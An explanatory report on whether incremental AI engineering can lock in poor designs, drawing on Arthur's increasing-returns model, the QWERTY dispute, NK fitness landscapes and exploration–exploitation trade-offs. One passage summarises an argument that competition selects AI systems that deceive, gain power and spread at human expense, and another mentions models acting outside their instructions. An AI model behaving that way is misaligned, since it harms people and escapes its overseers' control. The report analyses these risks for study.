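# Path dependence and local optimisation in AI development: can incremental engineering lock in poor design choices?

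## The argument and the background it needs

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time. Nearly all are currently large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Developers build each new model largely by improving the previous one. They keep what works, change a few parts, measure the result and release it, usually with rivals a few months ahead or behind.

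One worry about incremental engineering is that it can settle on a design worse than others within reach, and that so much then depends on this design that the burden of switching outweighs the gain to those who could switch. Economists call this lock-in, and they call a process path-dependent when different early events could have led to a different outcome. The usual examples are evolved organisms and older technologies such as the QWERTY keyboard. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on scenarios of catastrophe from AI, applies the idea to present systems. It predicts that early choices about architecture, data and training will leave "foundational imprints" on later models. This prediction draws on the general study of technology and society, and whether any particular choice in AI has this effect needs separate evidence.

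### A question from 2019

In 2019, a pseudonymous contributor called Grue_Slinky posted a question on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems behave as people intend: "What are concrete examples of potential 'lock-in' in AI research?" The question was a response to a talk by Ben Garfinkel, who had pointed out that the long-term course of a technology is often hard to change. Someone who had foreseen the importance of electricity or the printing press would still have struggled to say what to do differently. Grue_Slinky looked for exceptions, namely decisions that a relatively small group of far-sighted people could have changed and that had significant effects for decades or more.

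The first candidate was Python, the language in which machine learning researchers write almost all their code. Before a program runs, Python does little to check that each piece of data is of the kind the code expects. If the field had started with OCaml, which has strict checks, certain software errors would be rarer. Switching would also have been much easier while the field was small. Yet Grue_Slinky could not see, even in hindsight, how anyone would have steered researchers to OCaml, and thought it very unlikely that the missing checks would lead to catastrophe.

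The other candidate came from reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Researchers usually defined the score in advance with a formula called the reward function, but a good formula is hard to find for complicated tasks. Grue_Slinky imagined researchers growing comfortable with makeshift formulas while software libraries and textbooks were built around them. Methods that are probably safer would then stay obscure because they take more effort to start using. One such method is reward modelling, in which a second model learns from human judgments what to reward. But Grue_Slinky also expected researchers to flock to reward modelling if the AI company DeepMind clearly showed it to be better, and conceded that both examples were fairly weak.

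Later practice mostly bears out the doubt about reward functions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a reward model, is now a common stage of training, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) notes, so the habit of writing rewards by hand did not prevent developers from adopting learned ones. But developers also use verifiers that score whether a model completed a task, and when the verifier is a test somebody wrote beforehand, it is a hand-written reward too. In 2022 Matthijs Maas, who works on AI governance, suggested the "hardware lottery" as another possible case of lock-in. This is Sarah Hooker's term for the way available machines favour some research ideas over others. Maas granted that it had not really been permanent either.

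### The argument in five premises

Python fails as an example because the choice of language seems to matter little, and hand-written rewards fail because researchers could abandon them. A serious case for concern has to answer both objections, and it rests on five premises.

1. Developers choose the next step mainly by near-term gain. A change goes in if it soon raises test scores, lowers costs or wins customers. *Headroom for AI development*, a post that looks back over machine learning, offers speech recognition as a precedent: the field spent decades on hidden Markov models, a statistical method that treats speech as a chain of unseen states, at the expense of other designs. Developers' own accounts of how they pick designs bear on this premise, and so do studies of whether a search by small steps gets stuck.

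2. Other designs were reachable. A better design that nobody could have built at the time, for want of data, chips or ideas, does not count. One participant in the 2019 discussion thought it probably inevitable that AI research would arrive at something like today's deep learning. If so, the premise fails for the broad approach and can hold only for choices within it. The most direct test is to give a rival design the same data and computing budget. Cases in which separate lineages of organisms, or separate inventors, reached the same solution count against the premise.

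3. Adopted designs become costly to change. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes AI models, programming tools, training data, benchmarks and engineers' skills as reinforcing one another, so that wide use of one platform gives firms a reason to fit their work to it. The history in *Headroom for AI development* cuts the other way, since deep learning did in the end displace hidden Markov models. The price and duration of actual switches are the relevant evidence, along with any sign that AI labour lowers the price. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) fears the reverse: AI that makes work inside an existing framework more productive also makes leaving it a greater sacrifice.

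4. Some adopted designs are worse in ways that matter. "Worse" needs a yardstick, and a design can be ahead on capability or cost while behind on safety. Direct comparisons between designs help with the first two. For safety, it matters whether people can read enough of a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and whether faults in one model reappear in its successors.

5. Foresight could have avoided some of these errors, or still can. The Python case shows the difficulty, because change was cheap at a time when few people had reason to care. A historical case supports the premise if somebody gave a warning at the time, for reasons that held up, and the alternative was affordable. For choices still open, *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* sees room for action where standards have not yet settled, and recommends interoperable tool interfaces, reproducible evaluations and research into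 alternative architectures.

Lock-in needs only that developers choose for near-term benefit, pick from the alternatives within reach, and find the design hard to change later. But lock-in to a good design does no harm, and a bad design that no one could have known to avoid needs repair but offers no lesson about planning. The argument claims only that *some* designs go wrong in this way, so one well-supported case would establish it, and a component that avoids the problem, as the reward function largely did, does not refute it. Each case is evidence only about the component it concerns, so trouble with chips is not evidence of trouble with training data.

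### Two claims that are easy to confuse with it

Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" for something much larger than a persistent engineering choice. Formation Research's *what is lock in* defines lock-in risks as the probabilities that features of the world, typically negative elements of human culture, become stable for long periods. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The paper argues that people could use it to store a set of values without loss and build institutions that pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It mostly argues that this is feasible and says little about how likely anyone is to do it. The five premises don't require artificial general intelligence or anyone who wants the outcome, and a poor design that lasted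 ten years would satisfy them.

Another argument applies natural selection to AI. It holds that companies and armed forces compete and copy the systems that serve them best, so that over many rounds the surviving systems are those that deceive, gain power and spread at human expense. Both arguments rely on competition, but they explain differently why a bad trait persists. In the Darwinian account, the trait gives developers a competitive advantage, so one who removed it would fall behind. Under lock-in, the trait persists even though a better design would outperform it, because nobody will take on the expense of switching. Reducing that expense would therefore relieve lock-in but would not by itself stop selection for selfish systems.

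### How developers build a frontier model

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fairly standard sequence of training steps. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) observes that many leading companies do not publish their training methods. By contrast, the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six models with their data, code, logs and intermediate versions, and documented the work in *K2-Horizon* (2026).

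Developers start from an architecture, the plan that sets what numbers a neural network holds and how it combines them. Most large language models use the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention lets the network relate each token (a word or piece of a word) to other tokens in the text. The K2 Team kept the transformer, and for three of its models it also took the depth, width and attention layout from existing Qwen3 models, as established baselines. Its own contribution to the architecture was to modify three components. A model with all three changes, which uses only part of its network for each token, nearly matched a conventional model that uses seven times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers) per token. Improving an inherited architecture can still bring substantial gains, which gives developers a good reason to keep doing it.

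Developers train large models in data centres on specialised chips called accelerators; a single rack of one current type holds 72 of them. Meta and several other developers define their training in PyTorch, a shared software library that relies on lower-level code tuned to a particular chip. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), for instance, says that training a small model on AMD chips required optimizer and low-level programming work specific to AMD. How a team divides a model among chips can also depend on the speed of the connections between them. In one large training run, Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days and traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware.

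In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, which start out random, to improve its predictions of the next token in a text. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. This stage takes most of the computing power, so the team made the key decisions beforehand, based on small experiments. It chose the mix of data using predicted benchmark scores for full-sized models, which is a clear example of selection by measurable gain. A shorter middle stage followed, with about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data and much longer documents.

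Pretraining yields a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training turns it into one. Developers show the model worked examples, or collect human preferences between answers, train a reward model on those preferences, and adjust the language model towards answers that score well. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained separate experts in five areas, including search and tool use, and merged their parameters. It then used a last round of worked examples to address gaps found in testing. All of these steps work on the model's output. As *Who Put the I in AI?* points out, nobody in post-training checks the model's internal states, so a flaw that leaves no trace in the output can remain.

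Some developers write down how their models should behave in a document called a model spec; Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The document guides post-training and the tests that follow. Developers also train models to write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering or acting. They connect the finished model to tools such as a search engine or a sandbox for running code.

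Older models also contribute to the training of new ones, because much training text is now synthetic, which generally means an existing model wrote it. The K2 Team produced roughly ten trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining. Such text is one way habits could pass from an old model to a new one without anyone deciding to keep them. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* raises that possibility about model specs, which are written for models of the near present but produce behaviour that may transfer to later models by default.

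### How quickly each part can change

The table gives rough estimates of the time a developer needs to change each part once a replacement design exists. Finding the replacement and persuading customers to accept it can take far longer.

| Part | Time to change | What the change involves |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the model spec | A day | Editing a document; the model's trained behaviour stays as it was |
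| Tools and standing instructions | A day | Editing the software around a finished model |
| Trained behaviour, including the style of written reasoning | One training run, often post-training alone | New examples, rewards and tests |
| Pretraining data, including older models' outputs | One training run, from the start | Rebuilding the data and repeating pretraining |
| Architecture | One training run if the new design suits existing chips and software; otherwise several years | New training code, new small-scale experiments and a full run |
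| Chips, data centres and the software tuned to them | Several years | Design, manufacture, construction and reprogramming |

The amount of work in a training run varies widely. Post-training the largest K2-Horizon model took 13.3 days of running time, not counting preparation and waiting, while merging its five experts took a few minutes. Pretraining takes the most compute. Changes expected to take a day can also take longer. The merged model worked poorly with unfamiliar formats for connecting it to tools, so the team had to train it further.

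Chips are the slowest item, and AI may be starting to speed up their design. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reports that an AI agent designed a specialised accelerator in 80 hours, though it still calls the process of getting to manufacture "extremely expensive and slow". Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, claims to reach a checked description of a circuit up to 50 times faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cautions that no such industry figure measures the time saved on the schedule for a whole chip.

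A part can also move down the table and become harder to change. Developers once taught written reasoning mainly in post-training, where changes are comparatively easy. The developers of ZAYA1-8B put long chains of thought into every phase of pretraining and made them the majority of the data in the middle stage. They cite a 2025 finding that early exposure brings gains that later fine-tuning does not replicate. The K2 Team likewise introduced examples of models acting as agents well before post-training. The 2025 finding is about skill, and does not establish how far post-training can override a reasoning style learned early. If post-training cannot override it, a developer who wanted to change that style would have to repeat pretraining, whereas two weeks of post-training might once have been enough.

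## What path dependence and lock-in mean

Path dependence would not be a very interesting idea if it meant only that the past influences the present, which nobody disputes. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) describes that claim as recognising that some things are durable.

Economists usually mean something narrower by path dependence. The economic historian Paul David, in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), called a sequence of changes path-dependent when events in the distant past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the outcome. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so its starting point makes no difference. A marble released on a ridge between two valleys can end up in either, and a slight push decides which. Economists call processes like the marble in the bowl ergodic, and path-dependent processes non-ergodic. If every plausible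 history would have led to a design, that design is not path-dependent, even if it is old, widespread and expensive to replace.

Lock-in, by contrast, is about what it costs to leave a design, so either condition can occur without the other.

### Arthur's model

The best-known account of how small events can decide between technologies is the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which uses a model he had already worked out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People choose one at a time, each when an old machine wears out. They pick whichever technology gives them the higher return at that moment, and they keep it. Half of them, type R, have a natural preference for A, and the other half, type S, prefer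 B. Both types also gain more from a technology the more people have already adopted it, because it improves with use. Economists call this increasing returns.

An outside observer knows all the payoffs but not the order in which people will arrive. Arthur's "historical small events" are the events that determine that order, such as whose machine happened to break first.

Simple numbers show how the process runs:

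| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + number already using A | 8 + number already using B |
| Type S | 8 + number already using A | 10 + number already using B |

If the first person to arrive is an R, she compares 10 with 8 and takes A. If an S comes next, he compares 9 with 10 and takes B. While the two technologies have similar numbers of adopters, everyone follows their own preference. A's lead rises by one with each R and falls by one with each S, like a running tally of coin tosses.

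Now suppose A gets three ahead, with five users against two. The next S would get 13 from A and 12 from B, so he chooses A against his natural preference. That makes A's lead four, and the S after him has even more reason to choose it. No later order of arrivals can bring B back. In the same way, B takes the whole market if it ever gets three ahead. (At a lead of two, the type that prefers the trailing technology is indifferent, and the example assumes that it follows its preference.)

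From an even start this takes nine adopters on average. Write T₀, T₁ and T₂ for the expected number of further adopters when the lead is zero, one and two. The next adopter always counts as one, and then the lead grows or shrinks with equal probability:

- T₀ = 1 + T₁
- T₁ = 1 + ½T₀ + ½T₂
- T₂ = 1 + ½T₁

The solution is T₀ = 9, T₁ = 8 and T₂ = 5.

The same people can produce different outcomes if they arrive in a different order. If three Rs arrive before three Ss, all six end up with A, but if the Ss arrive first, all six end up with B. If the types alternate, neither A nor B has won after six arrivals. A's chance of winning is one half at the start, two thirds once it is one ahead and five sixths once it is two ahead, so the earliest arrivals have an influence that later ones lack.

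In this example it does not much matter which technology wins, because as many people prefer A as B, and by the same amount. But suppose type R's basic payoff from A is 12 instead of 10. If everyone uses the same technology, the average user is now one unit better off with A than with B. Type R also keeps choosing A for longer, until B is five ahead. A therefore wins five times in eight, and B wins the other three even though it is worse for the population as a whole.

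These results depend on increasing returns. Some technologies become less attractive with use, such as hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as builders run out of good dam sites. People then move towards the technology that is behind, and in Arthur's symmetrical model the market divides about equally. If adoption does not affect payoffs, the lead fluctuates randomly but becomes small relative to total adoptions, so the shares again approach one half. With increasing returns, the outcome can be inefficient, an observer cannot predict it from the payoffs, and it becomes hard to change. In the original example, a subsidy to B of slightly more than 1 would win over the next S when A leads by three, but the subsidy would have to exceed 98 when A leads by 100.

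To keep the model simple, Arthur assumed that adopters can't wait and don't need to guess what later adopters will do, and that nobody owns a technology or sets its price. He noted that both technologies can survive if the improvements from use eventually run out. But he also found in his 1989 paper that rational guesses about other people's choices can make lock-in more likely.

### A better technology that never gets started

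The 1989 paper also contains a table in which all adopters are alike but the two technologies improve at different rates. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reprint it in order to criticise it:

| Previous adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
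| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 | 34 |

The first adopter can get a return of 10 from A or 4 from B, and chooses A. This raises the return from A and leaves B's at 4, so every later adopter chooses A too. Each adopter picks the better option available at the time, but by the hundredth adoption A returns about 20, whereas B would have returned about 34 if it had been adopted as often.

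Because the adopters are identical, they always end up with A, whatever order they choose in. The table therefore shows lock-in without path dependence, as Arthur acknowledged. This may be the more worrying case for AI development because it doesn't require an accident. Adopters who choose by immediate payoff will miss the better design every time. A search by small steps can stop at a local optimum in the same way.

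The size of the loss depends on how one reads the payoffs. If early adopters keep gaining as others join, as with a telephone network, B is better for everybody once there are more than 30 users. If each adopter's payoff is fixed on the day of joining, the totals are equal at 70 adoptions (910 each), and after 100 B is ahead by 1,750 to 1,450. Liebowitz and Margolis give 50 adoptions instead of 70, and a total of 2,090 for B instead of 1,750, but their step-by-step reading of the table produces neither figure.

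Liebowitz and Margolis mainly object that real buyers and sellers would act to avoid this outcome. Adopters who expected a hundred others to follow could see that B was the better choice, and if the payoffs work as in a telephone network, they would pick it from the start. People did roughly this when they bought CD players before most music was on CD. A firm that held the patent on B could also subsidise early adopters. To match A's opening payoff of 10, it would have to pay the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each, 90 in all. After that, people would choose B without a subsidy, and the firm could recover the money from later customers. A's owner might offer subsidies too, but B creates more value in the long run, so its owner can afford to spend more. Liebowitz and Margolis add that the example works only if the technology that is worse at the start also improves faster with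 adoption, which need not be common.

The objection is a good one when someone can own the better technology and charge for it. It is weaker when the better design is a published idea that rivals can copy, because whoever bears the early losses cannot keep the later gains. Ownership does not always solve the problem either. *Coordination and Lock-In*, by Farrell and Klemperer, describes competition between incompatible networks as unstable at first and sensitive to random events, until it tips to a monopoly that newcomers find hard to challenge. A dominant firm can find incompatibility more profitable even when it is inefficient, and Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably seek it too often.

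### Which outcomes count as errors

An earlier paper by the same two critics, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), sorts claims of path dependence into three degrees by what went wrong and whether anyone could have known. It illustrates the degrees with the contest between the home video recorder formats VHS and Beta, which VHS won.

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which the contest between VHS and Beta can illustrate. In the first degree, the early choice has lasting effects but leaves no one worse off. This would be the case if the formats were equally good and VHS won by luck. In the second, Beta would have turned out better, but nobody could have known this while VHS was taking over. People may regret the result and find it expensive to change, but they chose as well as they could with the information they had. In the third, the information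 was available and a feasible arrangement would have produced the better outcome, yet people ended up with the worse one. Perhaps most buyers preferred Beta, but each was unaware that the others did too. Failing to switch to Beta today would also be a third-degree error if everyone could switch for less than the switch is worth, whatever people knew when VHS was taking over.

In their view, only this last case, remediable error, is a failure. Calling an outcome inefficient means that somebody could have done better by choosing a real alternative, even after counting the effort of finding out, persuading and coordinating. A design that beats the present one on paper is not a real alternative if nobody knew about it, or if switching to it would have taken more effort than it was worth.

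They argue that the real contest involved no error of any degree. Beta went on sale about two years before VHS reached American shops, and product tests found no consistent difference in picture quality. VHS used a larger cassette and could record for longer. Most buyers preferred VHS, and it was outselling Beta in the United States within months despite Beta's early lead. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

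The scheme is useful, but it puts a heavy burden on anyone who alleges an error. If buyers fail to coordinate, a defender of the market can always reply that coordination must have cost more than it was worth. If that reply is always accepted, remediable error becomes impossible by definition. A sensible response is to ask for evidence of what coordination would have cost. Definitions of lock-in also vary. In their 1998 article, Liebowitz and Margolis reserve the term, as used in this literature, for an inferior outcome where people know of a better one and could switch without great expense. This report uses a broader definition, under which a design can be locked in because switching is expensive. Whether the design was an error is a separate question.

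They are also impatient with claims like "we would be better off today if we had spent a century improving the electric car". Such claims can be neither proved nor refuted, because nobody can check what engineers would have learned from work that was never done. AI has the same problem, since the leading designs have also had the most work put into them, but it is less severe than for cars because researchers can test a rival design directly at modest scale.

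### The switching test

A design is locked in when replacing it would cost the developer more than the replacement would bring in. Suppose a developer could replace a flawed component for $20 million, and the replacement would bring in an extra $3 million a year for five years, after which the whole system will be obsolete. The total gain of $15 million is less than the cost, so the developer keeps the flawed component. If nobody else is affected, this is the right decision, because switching would lose $5 million.

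Now suppose the replacement also brings 4 a year to people outside the company. The total benefit is then 7 a year, or 35 over the five years, which exceeds the cost by 15. Switching is worthwhile for society as a whole, but the developer still would not switch because its own share of the benefit is 15, less than the cost of 20. The same is true whenever the benefit to outsiders is more than 1 a year.

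In principle, the outsiders could pay the developer to switch, since it needs slightly more than 5 and they would gain 20. But there may be millions of them, each with a small stake, and many may not know they have one. Under the rule about feasible alternatives, staying with the old design is a remediable error if bringing about the switch through a subsidy, legal liability or regulation would cost less than 15. If it would cost more, staying is the best available outcome.

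Safety flaws should be treated separately from other flaws because of this difference between private and social gain. When a model is slow or makes mistakes in a customer's spreadsheet, the customer notices and will pay for something better, so the developer recovers most of the benefit of a repair as revenue. But when a model is prone to helping attackers or acting outside its instructions, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Liebowitz and Margolis expect errors to be rare because anyone who can fix one stands to profit, an argument that is weakest where the people who benefit from the fix are not customers. They limit their conclusion to markets, and accept that inferior arrangements might last a long time where no voluntary deal is feasible.

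Developers may also fail to notice safety flaws from their own experience. A benefit of 4 a year might consist of avoiding a 1% chance each year of losing 400 in a disaster. There is a 95% chance that no disaster happens in five years, and if none does, keeping the old design will look like the right decision in hindsight too.

Whether the developer switches also depends on when it learns of the flaw. If switching had cost 12 in an earlier year, with the same five years of gains ahead, a developer that knew about the flaw would have switched for its own benefit. An early warning can therefore make an otherwise unforeseeable error avoidable, and it is most valuable while switching is still cheap.

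### QWERTY

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard layout. In David's account, a printer named Christopher Latham Sholes applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its typebars tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so Sholes spent years rearranging the letters to reduce jamming. The arms maker E. Remington and Sons took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics completed the layout. One of their changes put the letters of "TYPE WRITER" in a single row so that a salesman could type the name quickly.

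QWERTY was not yet a dominant standard at the start of the 1880s, when there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival designs avoided the jamming problem altogether, and some used a layout called the Ideal, whose home row held ten letters that are enough to spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

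David's explanation begins with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the beginning. Employers then had more reason to buy typewriters that trained typists could use, and learners had more reason to choose a layout that many offices used. Each typist who learned QWERTY therefore made it more likely, though not certain, that the next one would. It also became cheaper for manufacturers to change their keyboards, while typists could not easily learn a new layout, so manufacturers adopted the one typists already knew.

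David described path dependence and a plausible mechanism of lock-in, but he also claimed that competition had standardised the industry prematurely on "the wrong system". His evidence was a rival keyboard layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. According to US Navy experiments in the 1940s, the efficiency typists gained by switching to it covered the cost of retraining them within ten days of full-time work.

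*The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by Liebowitz and Margolis, disputes that evidence. They traced most claims for the Dvorak keyboard back to Dvorak's own writings, and found that Dvorak himself, as a lieutenant commander, had supervised the Navy study. They considered its design plainly rigged in his favour. The switching test also makes the ten-day figure hard to believe. David suggested that employers had little reason to pay for a skill that a typist could take to another job. But if retraining paid for itself in ten days, an employer would lose money only on typists who left before then, and large employers should have been eager to retrain their staff.

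Other evidence on typing speed suggests that the two layouts are close. In 1956 the US General Services Administration ran its own trial and found QWERTY typists about as fast as Dvorak typists, or faster. Liebowitz and Margolis, who are parties to the dispute, reviewed studies that used various methods and report little or no advantage for Dvorak. These results do not rule out a small advantage or greater comfort, but they count against a gain large enough to justify retraining for most people. Computers have since removed most of the other obstacles to changing layouts. David himself mentioned that the Apple IIc had a switch that changed its keyboard to Dvorak, so one person could change without waiting for anyone else.

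Some historians also question whether QWERTY began as an accident. Neil Kay's *QWERTY and the Search for Optimality* (2013) argues that the layout was a deliberate and efficient part of the machine it was made for. A companion paper, *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, reaches the same conclusion about foreign variants such as the French AZERTY. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) adds that competition and intellectual property strategy shaped the layout. These findings make QWERTY look less like an accident, but a layout that suited a typewriter with jam-prone typebars in 1873 could still be a poor choice for a laptop.

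QWERTY is therefore a reasonable example of a design that outlived the problem it was made to solve. It is a poor example of remediable error because nobody has shown that a much better layout was available and worth switching to. Such errors may still occur elsewhere, for instance in nuclear reactors or software standards, but David said in 1985 that his story could not establish how common they were.

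### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

Writers on the long-term future define lock-in without mentioning costs. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of the world as locked in when uncertainty about its long-run form falls sharply. Arthur's process with two types of adopter fits this definition well. At the start, each technology is equally likely to win, but once one is three adopters ahead, its win is certain.

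The two definitions can give different answers. In the table with identical adopters, technology B can never catch up, and by the hundredth adoption a lone user would gain nothing by leaving A, so A is locked in under the cost definition. It is not locked in under the uncertainty definition, because an observer who knew the payoffs would have predicted A from the beginning. The definitions can also disagree when the long-run outcome is uncertain. A chip design may be too expensive to abandon this year even though everyone expects it to be gone in fifteen years. The design is locked in for its owner, but the long-run form of computing hardware remains as uncertain as before. The cost definition is more useful for engineering decisions because it identifies who would have to pay for a change and how much.

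The philosopher William MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in", because "lock-in" suggests a state that can no longer change, whereas an early event can matter for the very long term as long as it makes a lasting difference to how things are likely to go. The distinction is also useful on shorter timescales. If a developer retires a model after a year, but text it generated has gone into its successors' training data, the old model may still affect how the new ones behave, even though nothing stopped the developer from changing course.

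## Local search and local optima

In Arthur's table with identical adopters, each adopter chooses the option that is better at the time, and they all end up with the worse technology. A developer can also end up with a worse technology by improving its own product one small change at a time, even with no other adopters to follow.

The set of possible designs can be pictured as a map on which each design is a point, similar designs are neighbours, and height represents quality. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a general theory of adaptive walks on rugged landscapes*, described adaptation as a walk on such a map. The walker keeps moving to a better neighbouring design and stops when no neighbour is better. Computer scientists call this hill climbing. The stopping point is a local optimum, which may be the highest summit on the map or a low hill separated by a valley from a much higher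 one.

Valleys appear when the parts of a design affect one another. Suppose a developer could replace its architecture, its chips or both, with these results:

| | Present chips | New chips |
|---|---|---|
| Present architecture | 10 | 7 |
| New architecture | 6 | 14 |

Either change makes things worse by itself, so a hill climber stays at 10, although making both changes would bring 14.

### Counting the peaks

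The NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman devised with colleagues, shows how the number of dead ends depends on this kind of interaction. *Rigorous Results for the NK Model* (Durrett and Limic, 2003) describes a system of N parts, each with two possible settings, which gives 2^N designs. A design's value is the sum of its parts' contributions. Each part's contribution depends on its own setting and the settings of K other parts, with a random number drawn for each combination of these settings.

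When K = 0, the best setting for each part does not depend on the others, so a hill climber can optimise the parts in any order and will always reach the landscape's only peak.

At the other extreme, K = N − 1, every part interacts with every other. Changing one part then redraws all the contributions, so a design's value can't be used to predict its neighbours' values. A design is a peak if it has a higher value than all N of its neighbours. The probability that it is the best of these N + 1 random draws is 1/(N + 1), so the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N + 1). This is about 93 for ten parts and about 50,000 for twenty. Kauffman and Levin estimated that a climber gets stuck after about log₂N steps, which is about three for ten parts.

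Even slight coupling creates many peaks in a large system. Durrett and Limic simulated 1,000 landscapes with 96 parts and K = 1, and the number of peaks ranged from 128 to over 30 million. These peaks are less of a problem than their number suggests, because in large systems with a low K most peaks are about equally high, and the best ones tend to be close to the summit. But heuristic calculations suggest that as K grows and coupling tightens, the typical peak becomes hardly better, per part, than a design picked at random.

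Modular systems are easier to search. Some parts in the model happen to have a best setting that does not depend on their neighbours, and Durrett and Limic show that these "cut points" divide the whole problem into smaller ones that a climber can solve separately. An engineer can create such divisions on purpose. The table takes ten parts and assumes that parts interact fully within a block and not at all between blocks:

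| Arrangement of ten parts | Expected number of peaks | Trials needed to find the best design |
|---|---|---|
| One block of ten | 93 | 1,024 |
| Two blocks of five | 28 | 64 |
| Five blocks of two | 4 | 20 |
| Ten separate parts | 1 | 20 |

The trials column assumes that the engineer can test each block separately. *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (Nowak and Krug, 2015) examines in more detail how the pattern of interactions affects the length of walks and the height at which they end.

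The components of an AI system differ in how much they depend on one another. A developer can rewrite the standing instructions of a finished model without changing anything else, which is close to K = 0 (no interdependence). Architecture, low-level software and chips are much more tightly coupled. Code tuned to a particular chip runs faster on it, but the coupling also means that a rival architecture has to start out on software and chips built for a different one.

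### Why a short horizon prevents exploration

A developer at a poor local optimum could try a distant design instead of a neighbouring one, but the trial lowers expected returns in the short term, and the new design may be worse. Suppose the known design returns 10 per period, while an untried one returns 15 with probability 0.2 and 5 otherwise. Trying it for one period reveals which.

During the trial, the developer can expect 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, which is 3 less than the old design yields. Afterwards, it keeps the new design if it is good and goes back to the old one if it isn't, which yields 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 per period on average. This gain of 1 per period depends on being able to go back. Over T periods, the trial yields an expected total of 7 + 11(T − 1), compared with 10T for keeping the old design, so it is worthwhile only if T is greater than 4.

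By that standard, a manager who looks three quarters ahead would be right to refuse the trial, while one who looks twenty quarters ahead can expect to gain 16 from it. If the project has a constant chance of surviving each period, the trial is worthwhile only if that chance is above 75%. Even a patient manager may have trouble defending such trials, because four in five fail.

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, called the two activities exploitation and exploration, the names most later writers use. Exploitation is refining what an organisation already does, and exploration is searching for something new. He argued that organisations drift towards exploitation because its returns are more certain, arrive sooner and go to the people who did the work. Practice strengthens this tendency. If experience raises the known design's return from 10 to 12, the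 trial in the example is worthwhile only over more than nine periods, instead of more than four. A firm can become so skilled at an inferior method that a better one it has not practised is no longer worth trying.

March also simulated an organisation of 50 people with beliefs about 30 facts. The members learned from an official code of beliefs, and the code was updated to reflect the beliefs of members who were right more often than it was. When members adopted the code slowly, the organisation's beliefs ended up more accurate, because the code could improve only while some members still disagreed with it. In a version where the facts changed occasionally, the beliefs of an organisation with permanent staff eventually became no more accurate than guesses. Replacing about a tenth of the members with novices each period prevented this, even though the novices knew less than the people they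 replaced.

### What rivalry adds

Competition can make a developer favour short-term results, because customers may leave while it experiments. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) models two firms that must experiment to find out which version of a service works best. Each user picks one firm, and a firm learns only from its own users. If every user picks the firm they expect to serve them better, each firm's best strategy is to offer whatever currently looks best and never experiment deliberately, which leaves users worse off. If a small fraction of users choose at random, both firms always have some users to learn from, and a firm that is sufficiently better at experimenting eventually wins all the other users.

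In simulations where users judged firms by recent performance, the purely short-sighted strategy often won under strong competition. Early entrants had more reason to experiment than late ones. The simulated firms ran all their experiments on paying users. AI developers, however, can test many ideas on small models that customers never see, so competitive pressure should affect product behaviour more than architecture research.

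The risk of being copied can also deter exploration. Brânzei and Peres (2019), in *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation*, analysed a game in which two players repeatedly choose between an option with a known success rate and a risky one. Each player sees the other's choices but not the results. A lone player gives up some immediate reward to learn about the risky option. Players who care only about beating each other give up less, because a rival can copy a discovery, but they still explore a little. Players who want to maximise their joint reward explore more than a lone player.

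With the earlier numbers, copying can make the trial not worth running, however long the horizon. If a developer cares only about its lead, and a rival copies any success after two periods, the trial gives up 3 for an expected lead of 2. The trial would be worthwhile only if the lead lasted more than three periods.

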